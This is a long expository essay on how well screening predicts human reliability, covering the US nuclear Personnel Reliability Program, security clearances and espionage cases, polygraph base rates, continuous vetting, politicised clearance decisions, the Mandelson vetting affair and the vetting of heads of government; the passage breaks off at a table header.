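Tommy Metcalf was a fire-control technician on the submarine *Alaska*, one of the crew members who would carry out an order to fire its 24 missiles. In July 1989 he answered an elderly couple's advertisement, went to their home and murdered them. The Navy reviewed his records and reportedly found no problems with the screening, which means that staff can follow every step correctly and still certify a man who goes on to commit murder. A month later, police arrested Commander William Pawlyk for stabbing a man and a woman to death. He had commanded a submarine group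 at Bangor, but by then he was running a reserve unit in Oregon.

In January 1990 Shyam Drizpaul, a fire-control technician on the submarine *Michigan*, shot and killed two crewmates. He then killed a pawn shop clerk while trying to get another pistol, wounded her brother, and killed himself. Navy investigators learned afterwards that he was known to drink too much, carried an unregistered handgun and had claimed to be a trained assassin, but that nobody had told his superiors.

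These cases alarmed the public, and the Navy ordered a review, but they are weaker evidence against the screening than they seem. At the 1989 US rate of about 9 murders per 100,000 people, we would expect the 76,588 people in the PRP to commit about seven murders a year if the screening had no effect, and perhaps more, since many of them were young men. Abrams also chose Bangor because its year had been so bad.

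But the cases of Jelly and Drizpaul reveal a problem with the monitoring. The PRP relies heavily on people reporting their friends, and both men had behaved in ways that should have worried those around them. Abrams had warned in 1986 that camaraderie, peer pressure and inertia would hinder such reporting. A sailor who reports a crewmate's drinking may end that man's career on submarines over something that will probably cause no harm.

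Commanders also have a reason to overlook problems, because they have to fill their posts. Abrams describes an Air Force major who in 1969 let three men keep guarding nuclear weapons after learning that they had dangerous psychiatric problems. The major testified that he was short of staff. In 1982, congressional investigators reported on an Army missile unit where two drug dealers had named 125 users. Twenty-three of those users were in the PRP, and they stayed in it because nobody had enough evidence to withdraw their clearances.

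### Cheating, and a programme that rejected almost half

In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that dozens of missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been involved in cheating on tests about their work. Investigators found the cheating while looking into drug use. The officers held critical posts, so commanders had certified their integrity.

An independent review for the Department of Defense (2014), led by a retired admiral and a retired general, looked at why the missile officers cheated, and at a similar case among Navy instructors who ran training reactors. In both cases, tests meant to check whether people could do the job had come to decide their careers. The missile officers were under pressure to get the highest scores possible, and the questions had drifted towards rote memory and trick wording. The reviewers put much of the blame on the testing culture, though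 they did not excuse the cheating.

This is a different kind of failure from Metcalf's. If one officer cheats, the Air Force may have misjudged that officer, but if dozens do, the job more likely made ordinary people dishonest. Replacing them with others who had passed the same screening would probably have led to more cheating. The scandal also counts against peer reporting, because many of these officers must have known what their colleagues were doing, yet the Air Force found out by accident.

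The reviewers were even harsher about the PRP itself. At some units that needed a high proportion of certified people, it rejected 40 to 50 per cent of those assigned. Each rejection could leave a post empty for another 60 to 90 days. The reviewers cite the high rate as an example of inefficiency rather than a sign of high standards. Personnel offices were sending people to nuclear units without much regard to whether they would qualify.

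The programme had also come to focus too much on medical records. Units suspended people for a sprained ankle, a broken finger, or an eye appointment where the doctor might dilate their pupils. Commanders did this because inspectors went through years of files and could fail a whole unit over one irregularity. Defense Department rules did not require most of it, but the department's reviewers found no commander who had told his staff to stop. Commanders had told an earlier task force that stress over work, family and money was a far greater danger than a new medicine.

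All this changed people's behaviour for the worse. Some of the most conscientious avoided medical treatment they needed, because a suspension would leave their teammates short-handed. The programme could therefore lose track of their health. Others learned that they could escape unpleasant duties by saying they were stressed, which people called "playing the card". The reviewers concluded that the programme was "enormously wasteful, harmful" and did not achieve its purpose.

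### What has changed since

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, followed up on the reforms in *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017). GAO reported that the military had reduced its requirements to nine essential elements, including a clearance, a medical evaluation, an interview with the commander and continuous monitoring, and had made commanders solely responsible for judging their people. Inspectors now come every 24 months instead of every 18, and they ask staff how they would handle a given situation before reviewing files. Officials at one Air Force unit told GAO that people had become more willing to admit mistakes.

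The Air Force also moved its guards out of the PRP and into a separate scheme that governs who may carry a gun. At the end of 2016 there were 10,603 people in the PRP and 36,464 in the Air Force's scheme. Neither number is comparable with the 66,510 of 1990, because the PRP no longer covers those guards and the Air Force's scheme includes guards at bases with no nuclear weapons.

When it made this change, the Air Force reviewed 3,167 guards whom the PRP had previously rejected or removed, and found that 2,628 of them (83 per cent) could now qualify. Some had recovered from an injury or illness. Others had been disqualified under rules that no longer existed, including one about people whose work had suffered after hypnosis. This suggests that many of the earlier decisions were based on temporary problems or had little to do with reliability. But the Air Force was short of nuclear guards,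 so it had a reason to be lenient.

The Air Force let these 2,628 people back in, which also offers a rare way around the selective labels problem. Researchers could compare their later conduct with that of guards who never failed the screening. If the two groups behaved alike, the original rejections would have achieved very little. In 2017, Air Force officials told GAO that they had not yet reviewed how well the new rules were working.

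Later reports are inconclusive. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) found that the Pentagon was still carrying out the 2014 recommendations, but that a key measure of progress for the nuclear guards was unreliable because it came from morale surveys with low response rates, missing data and entry errors. The services must still report each year how many people they certify and decertify, but GAO's 2017 report gives only the number certified, so it can't extend Abrams's series.

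The Department of the Navy now requires its yearly reports to include the number of people certified for the first time. Abrams had to estimate how many people joined each year by assuming how long they stayed. With the new figure, the Navy could follow each year's newly certified people and calculate what share of them it later removes.

### Reliable for what?

People who handle nuclear weapons must never use them without a proper order, but they must always obey a proper order, because an enemy who thought American crews might refuse would have less to fear. The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) has to select for both, so it can't simply choose people who would never launch a missile.

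In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training to become a missile officer when he asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The question was reasonable, because the president alone can give the order and doesn't have to pass the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) or any similar screening. The Air Force took Hering out of missile training and later discharged him. It held that a launch officer needed to know whether an order was authentic, but not the state of mind of the person who gave it.

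Hering was less reliable by the Air Force's standard, because an officer who wonders about the president's sanity might hesitate. Anyone who thinks launch crews should be a last defence against a mad order would say the Air Force got rid of the sort of person it needed. The Air Force and such critics disagree about what the screening is for, so a better test of character could not settle the dispute.

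Under the procedure that Abrams describes, launching a Minuteman missile required the agreement of four officers, two in each of two underground control centres. A squadron had five centres, and any two could launch. If each officer had an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, both officers in a given centre would obey about 90 per cent of the time, and at least two of the five centres would obey more than 99.9 per cent of the time. On these numbers, the Air Force could have tolerated a few officers like Hering without endangering a lawful launch. But any other centre could also send a command to inhibit the launch, so a determined doubter might try to block it as well as refuse to take part. The calculation also fails if one officer's doubts spread to the rest.

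Preventing a nuclear disaster sometimes depends on judgement more than obedience. On 3 and 6 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American warning systems report a missile attack, and the officers on duty correctly judged that the warnings were false. Sound judgement is one of the criteria in the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), but the same judgement that helps an officer recognise a false warning may also lead them to question an order.

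The screening may also lapse in wartime. By 1991 the Pentagon was describing the PRP as a peacetime programme whose procedures might be impractical in war. Abrams points out that people nobody had screened or monitored might then control nuclear weapons during a crisis.

### What the absence of an unauthorised launch proves

No American has ever launched or detonated a nuclear weapon without authority. Adding up the yearly totals, PRP members served for about 1.6 million person-years between 1975 and 1990 alone. If each of them had been able to fire a weapon without anyone else's help, this record would be strong evidence of their reliability, because even a one-in-100,000 chance per person per year would have meant 16 expected launches.

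But they couldn't act alone. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and each person must be able to tell if the other does something wrong. Many weapons also have coded locks, known as permissive action links, so even a willing crew can't use them until someone higher up sends the code. Many members of the PRP were guards or drivers who had no means of launching a weapon.

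Suppose the screening had been poor, and one PRP member in 1,000 would have launched a missile without orders. That would have been about 120 people in 1975. If the military paired people at random, the chance that both partners were willing would be one in a million, and the chance that all four officers needed to launch a Minuteman were willing would be one in a trillion. We would still expect no launches. So the clean record is evidence that the whole system worked, but very weak evidence that the PRP chose the right people.

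This arithmetic holds only if people fail independently, and they often don't. Four people who share the same habits are a much weaker safeguard than it suggests. One officer might also persuade or threaten another. The cheating at Malmstrom spread among colleagues, and in 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded nuclear weapons onto a bomber by mistake and sent them to Louisiana. Several people should have noticed, but each seems to have relied on the others to check.

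Submarines are a harder test of screening, since for decades their missiles had no coded locks. In 1986 the captain and several officers of a missile submarine could have launched without a code from outside. The Navy said at least 30 people on board would have had to cooperate, though others thought the number was lower. Abrams thought the Navy had no way to stop a crew determined to fire. No crew ever launched without authorization, so locks can't fully explain the clean record. But a rogue captain would have needed accomplices, so we can't tell whether good screening or the difficulty of finding enough people to help prevented such a launch.

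Crews who had not gone through the PRP offer a rough comparison. Americans handled nuclear weapons for more than a decade before the programme began, and none of them set one off without orders either. The record could therefore have been clean without the PRP, though this doesn't show that the programme is useless, because there were fewer weapons for much of that time and the controls were different.

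A better test of the screening is what one person can do without help, and on that test its record is much worse. John Walker, a communications specialist on a missile submarine, was in the PRP and sold naval secrets to the Soviet Union from 1968 until the 1980s. He could copy a document without a second key. Drizpaul could carry a gun without anyone's permission, and the sergeant at Sculthorpe needed only a pistol and a few minutes near a bomb.

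## What do security clearances predict?

John Walker, the submariner who sold naval secrets to the Soviet Union, had convictions for burglary before the Navy gave him a security clearance, an official finding that it could trust him with classified information. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) says the convictions "accurately predicted" his attitude to other people's property. But young offenders commonly chose the armed forces over jail at the time, and most of them presumably never sold a secret, so turning them all away would have excluded many trustworthy sailors along with Walker.

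### How someone gets a clearance

Americans can't apply for a clearance on their own. An employer must first choose them for a job that needs one and then sponsor them, as PERSEREC's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. (PERSEREC is the Defense Department research centre that published Herbig and Wiskoff's study.) The next steps are a background investigation, a decision, and further checks for as long as the person holds the clearance (Congressional Research Service, 2013).

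The applicant fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages on topics including past addresses and jobs, relatives abroad, debts, arrests and drug use. Investigators compare the answers with police, credit and other records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them. The file then goes to an adjudicator, an official who usually does not meet the applicant.

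The adjudicator works from 13 guidelines. Four concern ties to other countries or causes: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities. Seven cover money, alcohol, drugs, crime, sexual behaviour, mental health and "personal conduct", which mostly means lying. The remaining two cover breaches of security rules and misuse of computers.

Each guideline lists reasons to refuse a clearance and mitigating factors that might excuse the problem. Under what officials call the whole-person approach, the adjudicator considers how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was at the time and whether it is likely to happen again. A bankruptcy that followed a child's illness counts less against an applicant than one that followed a gambling spree. Adjudicators do not add up a score, so two careful adjudicators can read the same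 file and disagree. Under the rules, they must refuse the clearance if a doubt remains.

Few applicants are refused. *Big Declines in Security Clearance Determinations*, a summary of an official report for 2014, gives the highest refusal rate among seven intelligence agencies as 9.2 per cent of new cases, at the National Security Agency. The highest rate for people already cleared was 2.2 per cent, at the agency that analyses satellite images. The agencies count in different ways, and the figures leave out everyone who saw the form and decided not to apply. Because of the selective labels problem, they also can't show whether the refusals were right.

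### Which guidelines have evidence behind them

Herbig and Wiskoff collected press reports, court papers and other public sources on 150 Americans who spied, or tried to, between 1947 and 2001. They found that 80 per cent had shown at least one of the problems listed in the guidelines, but they could not say how many cleared people who never spied had the same problems. They conclude that the problems cannot by themselves predict espionage, because so few of the many cleared people who have them become spies.

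The evidence is best for foreign ties. About 44 per cent of the spies had relatives, friends or business connections abroad. Foreign intelligence services recruited two-fifths of this group, but only 6 per cent of the others. Naturalised citizens made up 17 per cent of the spies and, by Herbig and Wiskoff's figures, 3.8 per cent of the American population. A comparison with cleared workers would be more useful, since vetters have to choose among them. Even so, the figures support the idea that foreign services approach people through such connections.

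The guideline on money, the most common motive in the study, also has some support. Herbig and Wiskoff report debts for 39 per cent of the spies, but they counted only debts that had made someone willing to sell information. The figure is therefore linked to spying by definition, and it does not cover the many cleared people who fall behind on a mortgage and sell nothing.

The evidence on alcohol and drugs is weaker. A little over a quarter of the spies drank too much and the same share used illegal drugs, but many of them were young servicemen, and plenty of their loyal comrades probably did too. An agency may still have good reason to refuse a heavy drinker, because the guidelines cover carelessness as well as treason, and a heavy drinker with no wish to sell secrets might still leave a briefcase in a bar.

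The guideline on sexual behaviour is the one based most on custom. For decades the government refused clearances to gay people, partly on the theory that foreign agents could blackmail them. Coercion of any kind was the only motive for four of the 150 spies, and one of several motives for another four. The ban may have kept out people whom foreign agents could have blackmailed, but it also forced gay people who did serve to hide. Hiding should have made them the easiest people to blackmail, yet there is little sign that blackmail often worked.

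Jeffrey Carney's case suggests a different danger. In 1983 he was an Air Force sergeant in Berlin, miserable because he had to hide that he was gay. He told his supervisors, "You need to take my clearance." They sent him for counselling but kept him in the job because he would have been hard to replace. East German agents then offered him the acceptance he wanted, and he gave them secrets for years. In 1995 President Clinton ordered that sexual orientation alone could no longer count against an applicant for a clearance.

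Herbig and Wiskoff give no separate figures for mental health or outside activities, so those guidelines rest more on plausibility than on data. They summarise a 1988 Air Force study that looked for a profile that fit 23 Air Force spies and did not find one. The study suggested that many had spied because they had the chance, and were otherwise much like their colleagues. If so, an agency may learn more by assessing jobs than by assessing people. The Marine Corps took this approach after a guard at the Moscow embassy gave secrets to the Soviets in the 1980s, and stopped sending inexperienced guards to posts in the Eastern Bloc.

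### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Some agencies add a polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily signs while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) estimates what would happen if the government used it to screen 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies, assuming an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar would score as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest person. The model of police misconduct in Chicago scored about 0.75 on the same measure.

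An examiner still has to decide how suspicious a result must be before it counts as a failure. The council calculated the outcomes for a low threshold and a high one.

| | Set to catch most spies | Set to spare the innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 8 in 1,606, or 0.5% | 2 in 41, or 4.9% |

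With the low threshold, the test catches 80 per cent of the spies and wrongly fails 16 per cent of everyone else. That is eight of the ten spies and 1,598 of the 9,990 other people. If each case took two weeks to clear up, one investigator would need about 60 years to get through all 1,606 failures.

The high threshold keeps false alarms manageable but lets eight of the ten spies through. It classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, which an agency could easily present as a success, although passing everyone without a test would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

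Real spies are probably much rarer than one in 1,000. Herbig and Wiskoff's count of known spies peaked at 35 in 1985, when 4.3 million people held clearances in the Defense Department. Even if all 35 had been among them, that would be about one in 123,000. At that rate, the low threshold would have failed about 688,000 loyal people while catching 28 spies. Some spies surely escaped detection, but even ten times as many would be only about one in 12,000.

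The council thought real tests would do worse than its example. The 57 studies behind its estimates all dealt with specific incidents, typically mock crimes, in which someone knew exactly what they were lying about. A screening question, such as whether you have ever revealed classified information, is vaguer, and an honest person who once said too much at dinner may not know how to answer. A trained spy may also be able to control the signs the machine measures.

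Screening can have other benefits even if the polygraph doesn't work, because people who believe in it may confess, decide not to apply, or hesitate to sell a document. Publishing figures like these probably weakens that belief a little. The National Research Council advised treating a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Otherwise, it warned, officials might have to sacrifice the careers of many loyal people to improve their chance of catching one spy.

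Polygraph screening has a mixed record. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying. But when another CIA officer, Jim Nicholson, did not pass a routine test in October 1995, the result prompted an investigation of his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him the following year. The Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, later narrowed its screening. It had once expected to test more than 20,000 employees but cut the number to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

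### When spies turn

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) extended the study to 209 people, about two-thirds of whom held clearances when they began spying.

| Began spying | People | Held a clearance | Held none | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 (75%) | 12 (18%) | 5 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 (68%) | 21 (28%) | 3 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 (55%) | 29 (43%) | 1 |

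The falling share does not show that vetting improved. Prosecutors increasingly treated other offences as espionage, such as illegal exports of military technology, and people can commit many of these without a clearance. Of the 62 people who held no clearance, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access to secrets. In those cases, vetters had missed the accomplice rather than the person counted in the table.

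Neither study counts how many people meant to spy when they applied. Herbig and Wiskoff judge that very few did, and that most decided later, as their needs and opportunities changed. PERSEREC likewise says that so many damaging spies held high clearances because "people change over time".

That conclusion depends on which spies were caught. Somebody who plans to spy from the start and is trained by a foreign service is probably harder to detect than a sergeant who walks into an embassy with a bag of documents. About a quarter of the 150 spies were caught before they could pass on anything, so unsuccessful spies strongly affect any average. Cuban intelligence told Kendall Myers to find work in Washington that would give him access to secrets. He got a job at the State Department, and he and his wife spied for 30 years in all. People like him may well be rare, but we can't tell from the studies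 how rare they are.

Whether vetting can catch a spy depends partly on when the person turned, as two of the best-known American spies show. Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets in 1985, during an expensive divorce. Even a perfect investigation in the 1960s would have found no plan to spy, because there was none. Ana Montes had already agreed to help Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, also in 1985, and a better investigation might have discovered that.

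Robert Hanssen's case is harder to classify. He joined the FBI in 1976 and first sold secrets to the Soviets about three years later. In a letter to his Russian handlers, he claimed to have chosen this path at 14, after reading the memoirs of the British double agent Kim Philby, but the book came out when Hanssen was about 24. He may have been joking or exaggerating, but if a spy's own account of his intentions is this unreliable, an adjudicator could hardly have got a more reliable one from a questionnaire.

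Initial screening catches some people who hide their intent. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver, a young American who had studied in Shanghai, to apply to the CIA, and investigators exposed him in 2010 before he got the job. Reinvestigations have a poorer record. Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six people who gained or kept a clearance while they were already spying. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reviews despite living lavishly and telling conflicting stories about where the money came from.

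The case of the Army codebreaker David Boone, another of the six, is more encouraging because it shows that a check can limit the harm a spy does without identifying him as one. Investigators reviewing his clearance in 1990 noticed his debts and took away his access. They did not know that he had been selling secrets since 1988, and the FBI did not catch him for another eight years.

### The months before

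Herbig and Wiskoff report that 27 per cent of the spies had been through a personal crisis, such as a divorce, a death or the end of a love affair, in the months before they began. They caution that the true share could be higher, because press reports often left out spies' private lives. They add that most people have some kind of upset in any eight months, so crises may have been no more common among spies than among everybody else.

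Herbig's later study suggests that for many spies, a problem built up over months before something fairly small, such as one more lawyer's bill during a divorce, pushed them into acting. A third of the 209 people had trouble with debt, and about one in ten had marital problems. The immediate trigger seems to have been a financial crisis in 16 cases and a conflict at work or with another person in another 16. These are reconstructions from news stories written after an arrest, when reporters were looking for a reason.

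In one case the vetting seems to have added to the pressure to spy. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer who worked on stealth aircraft, was deep in debt after his marriage failed in 1984. His five-year review was coming up, and he feared that investigators would find the debts and take away his clearance, and that he would then lose his job. He tried to sell documents to the Soviets to pay what he owed. The buyers were FBI agents, and he was sentenced to life in prison. If he had expected the investigators to help him with his debts, he might have gone to them first.

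The government has tried to offer such help through employee counselling schemes, but staff don't trust a government programme to keep their troubles confidential. Colleagues are also reluctant to step in. In one national poll, half the respondents said they would immediately report a co-worker who broke security rules, and the other half would speak to the person first. Carney recalled from prison that people twice walked in on him photographing secret documents, apologised for disturbing him and left.

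The most damaging spies had usually held positions of trust for some years, yet the clearance system spent most of its money on vetting new applicants. Herbig and Wiskoff wanted more of it spent on vetting people who already had clearances.

### Continuous vetting

Under the old rules, investigators reviewed people with Top Secret clearances every five years and people with Secret clearances every ten. Herbig, Zimmerman and Chandler (2013) point out in *The Evolution of the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES) for Personnel Security* that officials typically collected no information about them between reviews. Someone could lose a house, develop a drug habit or start making unexplained trips abroad, and officials might not learn of it until the next review.

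PERSEREC spent some 20 years developing ACES to fill these gaps. The system takes the details on a person's form, searches more than 40 government and commercial databases, and flags anything that might breach the guidelines. An adjudicator then looks at the flagged cases. The government first called this kind of review continuous evaluation, and an executive order defines it as one that can happen "at any time during the period of eligibility" (quoted in Federal Register, 2014).

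The US Army began a small pilot of ACES in July 2011. The best-known results come from a 2014 review of federal vetting, which the government carried out after a cleared contractor, Aaron Alexis, shot dead 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. According to ClearanceJobs' *OPM Releases Security Clearance Reform Report* (2014), 21.7 per cent of 3,370 soldiers, civilian employees and contractors had adverse information that they had not reported. For 3 per cent, it was serious enough for the Army to suspend or revoke their clearances.

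The Army's records check found about 730 people with something unreported, and roughly 100 of them lost their access, at least for a while. As a share of everyone checked, that is close to the 2.9 per cent whom the nuclear Personnel Reliability Program decertified in 1990, though the program's figure came from a year of supervision. The Army's figures don't suggest that any of the 100 was a spy, but they do show that the old reviews left many problems undiscovered for years and that people don't reliably report themselves.

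The pilot's figures also allow a rough version of the comparison that Herbig and Wiskoff lacked. If 80 per cent of spies have a problem in their record and 21.7 per cent of all cleared people do, then someone with a problem is about 3.7 times as likely to be a spy as the average cleared person. That raises the chance from one in 123,000 to about one in 33,000. The two percentages don't measure exactly the same thing, since reporters may find problems that no database holds. But even if the true ratio were ten times higher, nearly everyone the system flagged would be loyal.

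Continuous vetting is more useful for finding people in difficulty before their problems get worse. It works best on problems that leave records, such as arrests and unpaid loans, but these may be becoming a less reliable sign of spying. Money was a motive for 45 per cent of the people who began spying in the 1980s, but for only 28 per cent of those who began after 1990. About 68 per cent of the later group received no payment. Myers spied out of admiration for Fidel Castro and could already afford a yacht, so a search of his bank records would have found little that looked suspicious.

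In 2021 the Defense Department finished enrolling its cleared workforce in automated checks. For most of them, these checks have replaced the old periodic investigation, although they must still update their forms. The computer system meant to run the whole process was due in 2019, but officials later postponed its completion to 2027. As a result, in 2026 the government is monitoring millions of people with a mixture of new and old systems.

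Automated checks have not removed the need for colleagues to report concerns, either. Jack Teixeira, an airman in Massachusetts with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. Air Force investigators found that his supervisors had caught him viewing intelligence he did not need to see, and that some had not reported all they knew.

### Clearances that a president grants or withdraws

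Clearance rules constrain officials much more than they constrain the president, who has authority over access to secrets. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed a memorandum granting interim Top Secret clearances of up to six months to everyone on a list that the White House Counsel would supply. In it, he blamed a backlog that he said the previous administration had created.

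Interim clearances are normal, and new administrations need staff quickly. But officials usually grant one only after a first look at the person's form and records. Under the memorandum, the president's lawyer could put someone on the list before that review. Most of the people on the list would probably have passed it, but for up to six months their clearances showed only that the White House wanted them there.

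On the same day, Trump also revoked the clearances of dozens of former intelligence officials who had signed a letter in 2020 suggesting that Russia might be behind the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop. In the order, he accused them of using the standing of the intelligence agencies to influence an election. He also used it to revoke the clearance of John Bolton, his former national security adviser, for putting sensitive information in a memoir. In March he withdrew access to classified information from Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and others, saying that their access was no longer in the national interest.

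In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, whom she accused of politicising or leaking intelligence. Critics called all these revocations retaliation. The charge against Bolton resembles the mishandling of secrets, which the guidelines cover. They don't cover signing a public letter, unless one accepts the government's view that the signatories had abused their positions. Many of those affected had left government and no longer saw many secrets, so revoking their clearances did little to protect classified information.

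Losing a clearance can matter more to someone who needs one to work. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, lost his in March 2025. In December a federal judge blocked the decision, finding that the government had probably punished him for representing its opponents. American courts have long been reluctant to question the government's decisions on clearances, and the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to one. Adjudicators can therefore follow the guidelines for millions of people while a few well-known cases are decided on other grounds.

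### Peter Mandelson's vetting

In Britain the trouble came from officials who overruled the vetters. In December 2024 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, named Peter Mandelson, a former Labour minister, as ambassador to Washington before he had passed developed vetting, the check for people who regularly see the most sensitive secrets. A government agency, UK Security Vetting, investigated Mandelson and rated the case a "high concern", according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Interim Permanent Under-Secretary at the FCDO* (2026), a summary of a letter from the Foreign Office to MPs.

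The agency could only make a recommendation. The Foreign Office's own security team made the final decision, and it granted the clearance against the agency's advice after a meeting on 29 January 2025 with Sir Olly Robbins, the department's most senior official. Robbins lost his job. When the story came out in April 2026, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ described overriding the advice as a rare step. The government said in a statement in the Gulf Daily News that neither Starmer nor any other minister had known about it until that week.

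The vetters' full reasons are not public. The Independent's *Mandelson failed security vetting for US ambassador role* cites sources who said the concern was his links to China's finance minister, the Russian oligarch Oleg Deripaska and a former Israeli military intelligence general. If so, the agency was acting on the idea best supported by the American data, that foreign intelligence services reach people through their connections. But any former trade commissioner and business secretary will know powerful foreigners, and so will most people a prime minister might want as an ambassador.

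Robbins told a committee of the UK Parliament that when he arrived he had found a "generally dismissive attitude" to the vetting, and pressure to get Mandelson to Washington quickly. He insisted that his department had still done the vetting to its normal standard. He also said that the purpose of vetting was to protect national security, and that it "is not there to determine fitness for office or reputational risk", since the prime minister had already judged those.

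This distinction matters in judging whether the vetters were right. Starmer dismissed Mandelson in September 2025 over his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which on Robbins's account was mainly a question for the prime minister. The dismissal does not confirm a warning about Russia or China. But by April 2026, police were also investigating an allegation that Mandelson had leaked government documents to Epstein, which is the kind of conduct vetting exists to prevent. If the allegation is true, the vetters turned down someone who was a risk, though perhaps for a different reason.

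Because Starmer had already announced Mandelson's appointment, refusing clearance would have embarrassed him in front of a new American president. The Institute for Government, a think tank, reports that vetting must now come before an announcement, and that the Foreign Office can no longer grant this clearance against the vetting agency's recommendation. It also argues that process cannot replace judgement, since Starmer chose Mandelson before the vetters had reported.

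Vetters sometimes reject sound people, and under the new rule the Foreign Office can no longer correct those mistakes. Its old power to do so also offered a way to test the vetters' judgement, much as the Air Force's readmitted guards did, because anyone cleared against the vetters' advice went on to do the job.

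## Can anyone tell in advance how a head of government will govern?

An American president needs no security clearance and, unlike the missile crews who would carry out a launch order, goes through no reliability screening. The Constitution requires only that a president be a natural-born citizen, at least 35 years old, and a resident of the United States for 14 years. Government Executive (2016) notes that adding any security requirement would take a constitutional amendment. Someone who couldn't get a clearance for a junior Pentagon job can therefore still become president.

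The clearance system also rests on the president's own authority, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. Clinton (1995) set out the modern rules in an order that applies to "employees", a term that excludes the president and vice-president. Any president can rewrite that order, so an official who vetted the president would be judging someone with the power to change the rules.

### Should anyone examine the president?

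The democratic case for the exemption is that voters should judge the candidates. An agency that could refuse a clearance to the winner could overturn an election. Voters may also disagree with the agency about what matters. An adjudicator might worry about a candidate's debts or foreign relatives even though millions of voters know about them and don't mind.

Candidates decide which medical and financial records to publish, so the public may know less about a future president than a commander knows about a crane operator. A successful career does not prove that someone is well. In *Assessing Presidential Character* (1974), Alexander George recalls James Forrestal, who resigned as secretary of defense in March 1949 after a highly successful career in government. The public soon learned that he was being treated for a severe mental illness, and he killed himself within a few months. His death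 shocked Washington, where people had assumed that such things did not happen to very important officials.

Most proposals for medical review deal with presidents already in office. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare a president unable to do the job, but cabinet members owe their posts to the president and have never tried it. The amendment lets Congress give the cabinet's role to another body. In 2017 Jamie Raskin, a Democratic congressman, proposed giving that role to a standing commission of doctors and former senior officials, chosen by congressional leaders of both parties. Congress did not pass his bill. The commission would have looked for incapacity, and a healthy president can still abuse power.

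Other people have suggested examining candidates before an election. The main objection is that whoever sets the test gains power over the choice. In Iran, the Guardian Council decides who may run for president, and in 2021 it approved seven of the 592 people who registered. An American panel would presumably be fairer, but experts can also let their politics affect a diagnosis. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, was psychologically fit to be president. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was not, although they had not examined him. The American Psychiatric Association later ruled that its members should not give professional opinions on public figures they haven't examined.

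A milder version would have doctors examine every candidate and publish the results, leaving the decision to voters. The panel would lose its veto but keep some influence, since it would still choose what to test for and how to describe its findings. A report of depression might end a campaign. The political scientist Gautam Mukunda thinks the evidence that Abraham Lincoln suffered from depression is "quite clear cut", though Whitford and Elkind (2012), in *Does experience really count for leaders?*, doubt that a business school professor is the best judge of this. If Mukunda is right, a panel that treated depression as a warning sign would have counted it against Lincoln, the president historians most admire.

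### Filtered and unfiltered leaders

Nobody officially vets presidential candidates, but party leaders, colleagues and rivals have usually watched them for years. Mukunda's doctoral thesis, *The paths of glory* (2011), sets out a two-stage theory based on this informal vetting.

A political system evaluates its ambitious members over a long period and drops the unusual ones, a process Mukunda calls filtration. By the end, the remaining candidates are so alike that it hardly matters which of them wins. But some leaders get around the filter, perhaps because they are famous for something else or because the previous leader dies. These unfiltered leaders may be very different from anyone the system would normally have chosen.

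In the second stage, the leader takes office and faces constraints from colleagues, legislatures and other countries. An unfiltered leader under tight constraints can't do much that is unusual. If the constraints are weak, such a leader can do things that no other likely leader would have done, and these may turn out very well or very badly.

Mukunda's thesis illustrates this with two British prime ministers. Neville Chamberlain had come up through the system, and Mukunda argues that his rivals would have appeased Hitler in much the same way. When Chamberlain disagreed with them, policy followed their preferences. Winston Churchill was unfiltered, and his unusual preferences decided what Britain did. The argument is plausible, but it depends on guessing what other people would have done as prime minister, which is the same problem vetters face. The thesis also looks at eight leaders from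 dictatorships, armies, business and science who are famous for their impact, and classes all eight as unfiltered. This is weaker support than it sounds, because Mukunda chose them for their impact and did not check how many unfiltered leaders had none.

### Forty presidents

In *Enter the Presidents*, a chapter of his book *Indispensable* (2012), Mukunda predicts that unfiltered leaders should have a bigger impact than filtered ones and that their performance should vary more. He tested the second prediction by combining historians' rankings of American presidents into a single list. If he is right, unfiltered presidents should cluster near the top and bottom of that list.

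Whitford and Elkind describe how Mukunda sorted presidents into filtered and unfiltered, with eight years of national political experience in elective office as the dividing line. In an interview broadcast by the Californian radio station KAZU (2012), Mukunda said that 19 of the 40 presidents he studied were unfiltered, compared with at most three British prime ministers since 1832. Seven of the ten best presidents and eight of the ten worst were unfiltered, which leaves only four unfiltered presidents in the middle of the list.

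| | Top ten | Middle twenty | Bottom ten | Total |
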